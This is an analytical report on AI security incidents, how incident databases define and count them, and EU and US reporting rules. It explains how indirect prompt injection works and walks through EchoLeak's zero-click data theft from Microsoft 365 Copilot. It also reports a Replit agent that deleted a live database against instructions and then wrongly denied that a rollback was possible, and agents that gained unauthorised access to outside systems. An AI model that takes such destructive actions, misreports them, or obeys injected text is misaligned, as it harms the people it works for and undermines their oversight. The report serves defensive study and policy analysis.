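# AI security incidents and the pace of organisational defence

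## What counts as an AI security incident and as defensive capacity

An AI security incident is an event in which an AI system is attacked, is used to attack, or itself breaches the security of data or other systems. Such incidents became a practical concern once ordinary organisations connected language models, the software behind chatbots, to their email, files and databases. Defensive capacity is how much an organisation can prevent, detect, contain and repair in a given time. Judging whether incidents are outpacing defences requires deciding which events to count, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025.

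### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point is the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly causes actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so.

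These headings are broad. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation both count as harm to property, and "use" includes deliberate misuse. A lawyer who files court papers with AI-invented citations can therefore cause an AI incident, as can a fraudster who uses a deepfake. Most AI incidents are like these and involve no break-in, so a figure for "AI incidents" is a poor guide to security until the security incidents are separated out. The same technique can fall into either category. Using a cloned voice to persuade a clerk to pay a false invoice is fraud, but using it to persuade a help desk to reset a password is a security incident because it opens a computer system to an attacker.

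Definitions differ most over near misses. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats them as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI harms, also accepts "near harm", but Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, require that something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its own safeguard worked.

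A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets vendors and customers track the repair. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a report that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning software. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness, so the AI Incident Database classifies such a finding as an "issue" and doesn't count it as an incident.

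### Security and safety

AI security protects a system from malicious outsiders, whereas AI safety protects people outside the system from harm it causes. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Beyond Predictable Paths* because the two kinds of report need different facts. Conventional security reporting assumes an attacker, a flaw and a victim, usually the system's operator. Investigators want to know how the attacker got in, and a patch makes the next attempt harder. A safety report may involve no attacker, as when a biased output harms the person it concerns.

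The distinction also affects which incidents get recorded. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act depends on harm, not compromise, so a hijacked system that has hurt nobody does not have to be reported under that rule. One event can be both a security failure and a safety failure. For example, an attacker might take over a company's assistant, which is a security failure, and the assistant might then leak the records of customers who never used it, which is a safety failure from their point of view.

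### Target, tool, or neither

An AI system can be the target of an attack, as in Atherton and McGregor's example of a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account. The system can also be the attacker's tool, working as designed when someone uses it to write phishing messages or search a company's software for flaws.

AI systems sometimes do damage with no attacker present, which is a problem for security teams whose methods assume an adversary. The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents and hazards from the news, lists one such case in *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). During a server migration, the coding assistant Claude Code ran destructive commands that removed the production systems and backups of Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club. Pustozerova and colleagues mention cases at OpenAI and Anthropic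 in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

These cases involve AI agents, which are systems built on language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and data. An agent told to move a website to a new server chooses the steps itself, whereas a chatbot asked to translate a paragraph only performs that task. Harm may result from a long series of agent actions that each looked reasonable, in which case an investigator has no single question and answer to examine.

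Tools let an agent run commands, alter files and call other services. To do this it needs credentials, either its user's or its own, and anyone who steers the agent can use them. Many agents also keep a memory, so an instruction planted today may take effect much later. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker may compromise an agent so gradually that the six months for which EU law requires operators to keep logs run out before anyone recognises the compromise. They add that none of these properties is strictly unique to agents, but all are far more pronounced in them.

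Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one body of text, and has no dependable way to separate instructions from material it should only read. An attacker who can place text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, can therefore hide instructions there. When the instructions arrive inside fetched content, the technique is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the AI system.

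*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input reaches a database as a command. Programmers can block SQL injection by holding input to a strict format. Ordinary language has no strict format, and a filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss an instruction in innocent wording. The software developer Willison (2025) attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a channel for sending data out. Removing any of the three prevents data theft even if the injected text gets through, but a useful office assistant tends to need them all.

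### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security tools, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider only had to email an employee hidden instructions that read like normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material, and its answer sent confidential data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking anything.

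Reddy and Gujral date the fix to May 2025. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was published on 11 June. INCIBE's Spanish catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

EchoLeak has no recorded victim. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the real world, according to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral nonetheless put "real-world" in their title and describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", although the theft was a demonstration against a real product. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of publicly disclosed events involving agents, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) draw the line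 at realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered, and code EchoLeak as demonstrated only. Their reading is better, but a victim would have seen nothing unusual, and the assurance that nobody used the attack comes from Microsoft itself.

The Replit incident caused harm without an attacker. Replit is a platform where users build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes how the agent reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent's messages then wrongly ruled out a rollback, according to Fortune (2025), and Lemkin recovered the data manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*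 (2025), whose text a language model wrote, still refers to "permanent data loss".

Whether the deletion was a *security* incident is debatable. Under Pustozerova and colleagues' distinction, it looks more like a safety incident, since nobody attacked the agent. But information security has long covered the integrity and availability of data as well as its secrecy, and deleting a database compromises both integrity and availability, whoever does it. Safety and security incidents also call for much the same protections: limits on what the agent can reach, a way to stop it, and backups. The deletion therefore counts as an AI security incident under the definition at the head of this section, as a breach by the system itself. EchoLeak, by contrast, is a hazard, because it is a vulnerability with a demonstrated exploit.

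| | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | Target | Source of the damage, no attacker |
| Realised harm | None documented | Database deleted, data later recovered |
| OECD definitions | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database rules | Presumptively an issue | Incident |
| Security or safety, in the sense of Pustozerova and colleagues | Security | Safety |
| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated | Realised |

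### How the definition changes the tally

The number of incidents in Kumar and colleagues' registry depends heavily on the definition used. The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Only 184 remain if the definition requires realised harm, and 92 if it also requires an attack observed in the wild. Another 92 records describe failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused realised harm.

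The largest of these totals depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Disclosures of flaws and research demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of the 285 involved realised harm. More research would therefore raise the total even if the number of victims stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the counts as a failure rate. Their warning goes against the commercial interest of their employer, which sells security products for agents.

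Even a fixed definition can be applied inconsistently. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*), and the results do not always follow the OECD's own wording. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) concerns a flaw, much like EchoLeak, that the vendor patched after researchers disclosed it. The monitor labels it an incident "even though no exploitation was confirmed". Under a definition that requires actual harm, it should have been a hazard. The hazard category is also applied loosely. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a security vendor's forecast about AI agents, although nothing had happened to anyone.

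### Defensive capacity

Defensive capacity has four functions. Prevention means stopping an attack or a mistake before it does harm, and detection means noticing one that got through. Containment means limiting how far the damage spreads, for instance by revoking an agent's credentials, and repair means fixing the flaw and restoring what was lost.

An organisation can be strong in one function and weak in another. Microsoft had a filter against injected prompts before EchoLeak, but the attack got past it, and people outside the company detected the problem. At Replit, the code freeze was a preventive instruction that nothing enforced. Fortune reported that chief executive Amjad Masad afterwards announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation keeps an agent's errors away from live data.

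A list of such controls does not measure capacity, because each function takes time and staff. Microsoft took about four months to close EchoLeak completely. If an attacker had found the flaw in February, that repair would have come far too late, while a four-day repair would have given much better protection. The pace of prevention matters too, such as how many new agents' permissions a security team can review in a month. If a team can handle 20 incidents a month and 25 arrive, it will be 60 behind after a year, even if all its controls work.

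Organisations also have to keep fixing related flaws after a successful repair. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not the general weakness behind it. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) covers a later flaw of the same kind in Copilot, which the security firm Varonis discovered, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) covers another, which Microsoft patched in August 2026.

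The central question is whether the incident rate is growing faster than defensive capacity. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of AI deployment or use during which an incident could have happened. A yearly count of incidents can rise with wider use even if the rate does not. The count also depends on reporting propensity, the probability that an incident is noticed and entered in a given record. That probability is likely to be low for shadow AI, the tools that employees use without their organisation's approval or knowledge. A security team's workload is the incident rate multiplied by the exposure, so the team needs more capacity as use spreads, even if the rate is steady.

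## How public databases count incidents, and what the counts show

No authority keeps a complete register of AI security incidents. The published totals come from a handful of databases that researchers, companies and an international organisation compile from news stories and technical disclosures. To record an event, the compilers have to find a report of it, decide whether it qualifies, check that it isn't already recorded, and label it. The totals depend heavily on how they do this. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for all of 2025, while the OECD's monitor added nearly that many in an average month that year.

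### The AI Incident Database

Editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand from published reports, which they find themselves or receive from the public. For each report, an editor decides whether AI played a large enough part and whether harm or near harm occurred. The editor then adds the report to an existing incident or opens a new one with the next ID number, so a widely covered event counts once. In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed incident 1697 and report 7977 as the newest, which suggests between four and five reports per incident.

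The most quoted annual figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. It gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number was under 100 before 2022. Stanford HAI uses the database as its main source because the records are reliable and stable, but cautions that manual review is slow and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

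Annual totals keep changing because the editors add incidents from earlier years. The 2024 total of 233 had already appeared in the 2025 edition of the AI Index, and the editors added at least eight more incidents from 2024 between February and April 2026 alone. Comparing 233 with 362 is fair only if the editors had searched equally thoroughly for incidents from each year by the time Stanford HAI took its figures, and nothing guarantees that they had.

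The size of each new batch is easier to determine. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, publishes a summary every three months. The table combines Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, with his February 2026 roundup and the roundups of May and August 2026.

| Period in which editors added the records | Incident IDs | New records |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
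| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

Much of the increase from 109 to 148 records comes from what the editor, Atherton, chose to look for. AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to read the local press and work backwards through older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 titles concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase would fall from 39 records to 24. The previous batch also included a concentrated search, in Balkan news and fact-checking sites.

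### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor uses software for the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. It gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same thing into "events". The monitor retrieves only events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, which leaves about 1,000 a day.

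Language models then classify the events. According to the OECD, a small model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models use short summaries at this stage. They then repeat these steps on the full articles, and the most common label among the articles replaces the event's original label. For example, an event that GPT-4o first labels an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm.

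The last step is to merge reports of the same event. The software turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries whose vectors point in the most similar direction. It then uses another language model, o3-mini, to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. The software can add articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. This is a particular weakness for security incidents, because companies often disclose a breach weeks before they disclose its cause.

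The public list appears to combine unrelated events in one entry and to split a single event across two others. OECD's *AIM* (2025), the monitor's continually updated front page, carried an entry dated 4 September 2026 titled "OpenAI AI Agents Cause Security Breach and Copyright Lawsuit". It joins a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to an unrelated lawsuit over news articles used for training. The explanation that a language model wrote for the entry's label mentions neither of these, only unauthorised posts on other websites. Entries for 10 and 11 September, both counted as incidents, concern Anthropic's account of hostile groups misusing its Claude models and probably stem from one disclosure.

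In mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,000 incidents and hazards combined, so the total overstates the number of incidents. Eight of the sixteen entries on the front page at the time were hazards, and four of those reported only that somebody had voiced an opinion: a bank's chief executive in Australia, a deputy governor of India's central bank, speakers at a forum in Beijing, and two people arguing about Bitcoin. The sixteen are not a random sample, but they show how little an entry can report and still be classed as a hazard.

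Figures that exclude hazards are much smaller. Stanford HAI filtered them out and found a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average for 2025 of about 330 a month, or roughly 11 a day. The OECD's description of its method gives two daily figures for incidents and hazards together, "around 10" and an average of 30, and does not reconcile them.

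A single scandal may partly explain the January peak. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise photographs of real women and children, and media around the world covered the story for weeks. TIME cited one estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. A database that counts events might record the scandal as a few entries, or a few dozen if the coverage split into national stories. Either way, the scandal had little to do with attacks on AI systems.

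Comparisons over several years are also harder because the monitor used older machine-learning techniques to classify events until November 2024. The OECD has been re-annotating the earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, the change of classifier could account for part of any rise across 2024.

The OECD also expresses incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and this percentage has not risen with the count. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while OECD researchers described the share as stable in a presentation for the AAAI 2026 conference. The growing count therefore partly reflects the growth of AI news in general. The percentage helps correct for media attention, but it is a poor guide to incidents relative to AI use, because news and use can grow at different rates. Calculating an incident rate requires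 data on deployment, which the section on rates covers.

Shares can also mislead on individual themes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 clusters and tracks how each cluster's share of coverage changes. Cyberattacks are among the themes it follows. If deepfake stories surge, the share for cyberattacks can drop even in a year when the number of cyberattacks rises.

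### The MIT tracker's labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker contains no events of its own, though it is sometimes cited as a third count. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses a language model to relabel 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The labels record who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, how severe it was, and which of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains the incident belongs to. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can involve several types, so adding up the totals for each type would count some incidents more than once.

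The relabelling helps show which kinds of incident account for the database's growth. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that most of the recent incidents attributed to malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks on people, and very few are cyberattacks.

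How far can these labels be trusted? In a pilot that MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes, two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce a reference answer for testing eight language models. For severity the pilot used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

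κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared distance between two ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The two reviewers' agreement score for severity was only 0.31, meaning their disagreement was about 69% of what random ratings would have produced.

Several models matched or beat this human baseline, and according to the tracker's pages, the classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. For severity, that means little because the experts' own agreement was weak. The models did worse on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reference less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the human level on every set of labels, but the team had developed those instructions on the same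 ten incidents. The tracker is reliable enough to show that deepfakes and scams dominate, but not yet to show by what exact percentage severe security incidents rose.

### Picking out the security incidents

Atherton's roundups are the simplest way to separate out security incidents. Of the 148 records added from May to July 2026, he put 11, or 7%, under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Scams and impersonation had 27 records, and political influence operations had 25.

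In one of the 11 cases, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of prominent Instagram accounts. In a third, a ransomware operator reportedly targeted a production database in an attack driven by a language model. In a fourth, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden prompt injection aimed at an AI system called Galileu.

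The preceding batch had seven records of agents or software tools going wrong in ordinary work and five of malicious use, for a total of 12 out of 109, or 11%. The number of security incidents fell from 12 to 11 between the two roundups, while the database as a whole grew faster. Atherton warns against using these counts to measure how often a harm occurred, because the categories are editorial groupings. Timing also distorts the comparison, because he processed several notable agent events from late July after the cutoff and held them for the next roundup.

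The groups don't match this report's definition of an AI security incident, either. One of the 11 concerns a security firm whose AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to the blocking of another company's web domains, which is a mistake but not a breach. Atherton filed a database exposure at the social network Moltbook under privacy, although it allegedly revealed authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software into an account, as well as users' private messages. The scams include a fraud ring in Ahmedabad that reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's national identity record, but the change could help the ring get into his accounts.

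The MIT labels give another estimate. On the AI Incident Database's page for these labels, 76 of 988 labelled incidents fall under "Privacy & Security", a domain that combines attacks on AI systems with leaks and unwanted inferences about people. Cyberattacks carried out with AI belong to a different domain, malicious actors, which has 283 incidents. Fraud and manipulation account for 193 of those, and disinformation and surveillance for 84, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together. Even if the 76 and the six were all security incidents, they would make up 8% of the total. Some breaches with no attacker, like the Replit deletion, are probably counted under system failures instead.

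These proportions give context for a figure widely quoted in security marketing, that there were 233 AI incidents in 2024, up 56.4% from an implied 149 in 2023. The figure comes from the 2025 AI Index, which took it from the AI Incident Database. It covers every harm the database accepts, including deepfake pornography, invented legal citations and robotaxi collisions, but some vendors misquote it as a count of AI *security* incidents.

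RockCyber, a security consultancy, lists the 37 records that editors added to the database in June 2024. Nine concerned disinformation and deepfakes, eight safety and reliability, seven biased or failing algorithms, five privacy, five fraud and three education. The list had no category for cyberattacks. If security made up between 7% and 11% of the 233 incidents recorded for 2024, as in the groupings and labels above, the database held between 16 and 26 security incidents for that year. This estimate is rough because the proportions come from other periods and uneven definitions. With so few incidents, an editor who spent a month on a new source could raise or lower the count by half.

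### A record limited to AI-assisted attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that its operators aim to update daily, avoids part of this problem by listing only attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attacker used AI. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks: five from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

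The site grades the evidence for each of the 289 attacks. It rates 146 as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said the attacker used AI and gave evidence such as recovered prompts. It rates 110 as strong cases, in which a security firm inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and 33 as only suspected. Just 57 of the attacks have sources from two or more independent publishers, so they are less well corroborated overall than the grades suggest.

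None of the 27 attacks recorded in 2024 involved AI that carried out attack work with some autonomy. In 2025, 13 of 80 did, and in 2026, 79 of 177 did. Growing publicity is a less plausible explanation for this change than for the rise in total attacks, because the share of attacks involving such AI also grew, from zero to 45%. But publishers may prefer to write up an autonomous attack over one where a criminal only used a chatbot to polish a phishing email, and that preference has probably strengthened as agents became news.

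The label "hacking" also doesn't fit everything in the record, which includes a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice and a romance scam with AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt. Neither involved breaking into anything. Because the record covers attackers who use AI, it is not designed to capture attacks on AI systems by ordinary means, or incidents in which an agent deletes a database unprompted.

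Provider announcements can also produce clusters in a record this small. Five of the 27 attacks from 2024 are dated February and involve groups that used ChatGPT, which suggests a joint disclosure. If the provider had not disclosed these attacks, the 2024 count would be 22 and the growth into 2025 would look steeper.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to this report's subject because it covers AI agents and records how each event happened. Kumar and colleagues compiled it by searching 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, threat intelligence, and press and court records. They found 602 candidates for inclusion.

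The team admitted a candidate only if it could retrieve a source and quote a passage from it word for word that established the event or the vulnerability. It quarantined 52 leads that lacked this support and left them out of the statistics. A program then looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a human curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates, nearly one in five, and left 487 records.

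The registry leaves out deepfakes, studies of biased output, disputes over training data, and text-only tricks that make a chatbot say something forbidden without defeating any concrete safeguard. These categories make up most of the general databases. The registry is still not purely a security record, because it includes 44 records of physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, 43 of which involved realised harm.

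Each record covers a single flaw, event or campaign. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads gets one record, as does a flaw that a researcher demonstrated once on a test account. This rule stops heavy press coverage from inflating the count, but the number of records does not indicate how many victims there were.

One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second reviewer then checked all 487 records. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent readers. Such a measure would have been useful, given how much MIT's two reviewers disagreed.

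Every record has a class that describes how the event came to light:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The five realised cases in the disclosure and research rows are exceptions in which a demonstration affected real parties. In one, a researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

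The 38% in the bottom row is an average over classes whose shares are either near 1% or above 80%, so it depends almost entirely on how many records each class contains. It is not the chance that an agent incident does harm. If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with the same tiny proportion of realised cases, the registry would have 772 records, 189 of them with realised harm. The overall share would drop to 24%, although no organisation would be any safer.

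The high shares in the top two rows also reflect which incidents get disclosed. Attacks blocked by a safeguard seldom become public, and harmless mistakes by agents rarely make the news. The 84% therefore describes attacks that became public, and can't be taken as the success rate of all attacks.

Individual publishers can also shift the results. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and removing them raised the share to 31%. Without the ten most frequent sources, the share was 40%. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the 24% is 20% to 29%, but it widened to 15% to 38% when the team resampled whole sources instead of single records. Both intervals describe uncertainty within the registry's sample, not the risk of using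 an agent.

The same effect undermines what looks like the registry's most alarming result. Among those 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of cases where the system assisted a user, 24% where it was semi-autonomous, and 54% where it was fully autonomous. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the groups contain different mixes of records. About nine in ten of the records on assistants are disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with fewer than half of those on fully autonomous systems.

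Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters by recalculating the shares across all 487 records as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of classes. The shares became 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so they did not rise steadily with autonomy. The original pattern could therefore arise without any effect of autonomy. However, some of the groups contain only a handful of records, so the calculation can't show that autonomy is harmless.

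For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources also give no information on whether any safeguard worked or failed. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the counts to judge safeguards or rank vendors. They also acknowledge that their employer's commercial interest in agent security bears on what they collected and how they labelled it.

Companies can count far more agent incidents than any of these records include. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The Agent Incident Registry, which had stopped collecting three weeks earlier, had fewer than five hundred. Part of the gap may arise because a company can log every unauthorised action separately, while the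 registry would record a whole campaign once. The rest would be incidents that the companies knew about and the public did not.

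## Legal duties to report and confidential sharing

The public databases can record only what somebody has published. Other incidents reach regulators or peers privately, either because a law requires a company to report them or because the company shares them in confidence.

| Route | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident, defined by harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | Nothing routinely |
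| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Nothing routinely |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
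| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Personal data breach likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Nothing routinely |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report within a further month | National authority or response team | Nothing routinely |
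| US securities rules | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company judges it material | Securities and Exchange Commission | The filing itself |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation, voluntarily | An AI incident it wants to share | None | MITRE and participating organisations | Nothing routinely |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Article 73 deadlines. The Californian terms are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The GDPR, NIS2 and securities entries describe those rules as they were adopted in 2016, 2022 and 2023 respectively.

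### The EU's AI rules

Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that put a high-risk system on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report disruption of critical infrastructure to the authority within two days, the shortest deadline, and a death within ten days.

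The duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but most of the rules around it do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk requirements. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Pustozerova and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Until those requirements apply, authorities will probably receive few reports. The postponed requirements include the logging rules, so a provider that had to report an incident might lack the records to explain what happened.

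The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The separate duties for general-purpose models still stand. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models that the EU considers a systemic risk to track and report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice explains how. Its Commitment 9 adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make it work). Signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It is also a better trigger for security reporting than Article 73 because it names breaches explicitly.

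### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A bank whose customer-service agent leaks account data has no duty under the law, and neither does the small company that built the agent.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, the first three of which require actual harm. The first is unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury, so a theft that injures nobody creates no duty to report under this category. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside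 a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A report under SB 53 needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so SB 53 has not yet produced any figures that can be compared with the public databases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

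New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both use California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so all three states' laws have the same gaps in the definition.

### Rules that catch AI incidents incidentally

Ordinary cybersecurity and privacy rules apply to many more organisations, and their conditions for reporting are better suited to break-ins. If a criminal had used EchoLeak to take customer records from a European company, the company would probably have had to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours. The GDPR also counts accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, so a deletion like the one at Replit could qualify even without an attacker.

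However, none of these rules makes the involvement of AI a trigger for reporting. A company can meet its whole obligation by reporting that an intruder copied a customer database, without mentioning that the intruder did so by manipulating an AI assistant. Authorities may therefore hold reports of many AI security incidents without being able to identify them. The rules also cover trade secrets, customer data and harm to software unevenly. For example, a prompt injection that exposes a company's source code may matter greatly to the company but involve no personal data.

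### MITRE's confidential exchange

MITRE, a US non-profit known for its catalogues of attack techniques, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of incidents, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing them with participating organisations. This lets a victim tell its peers which defence failed without customers or journalists learning who was attacked. Organisations that submit incidents can be considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute as well as read.

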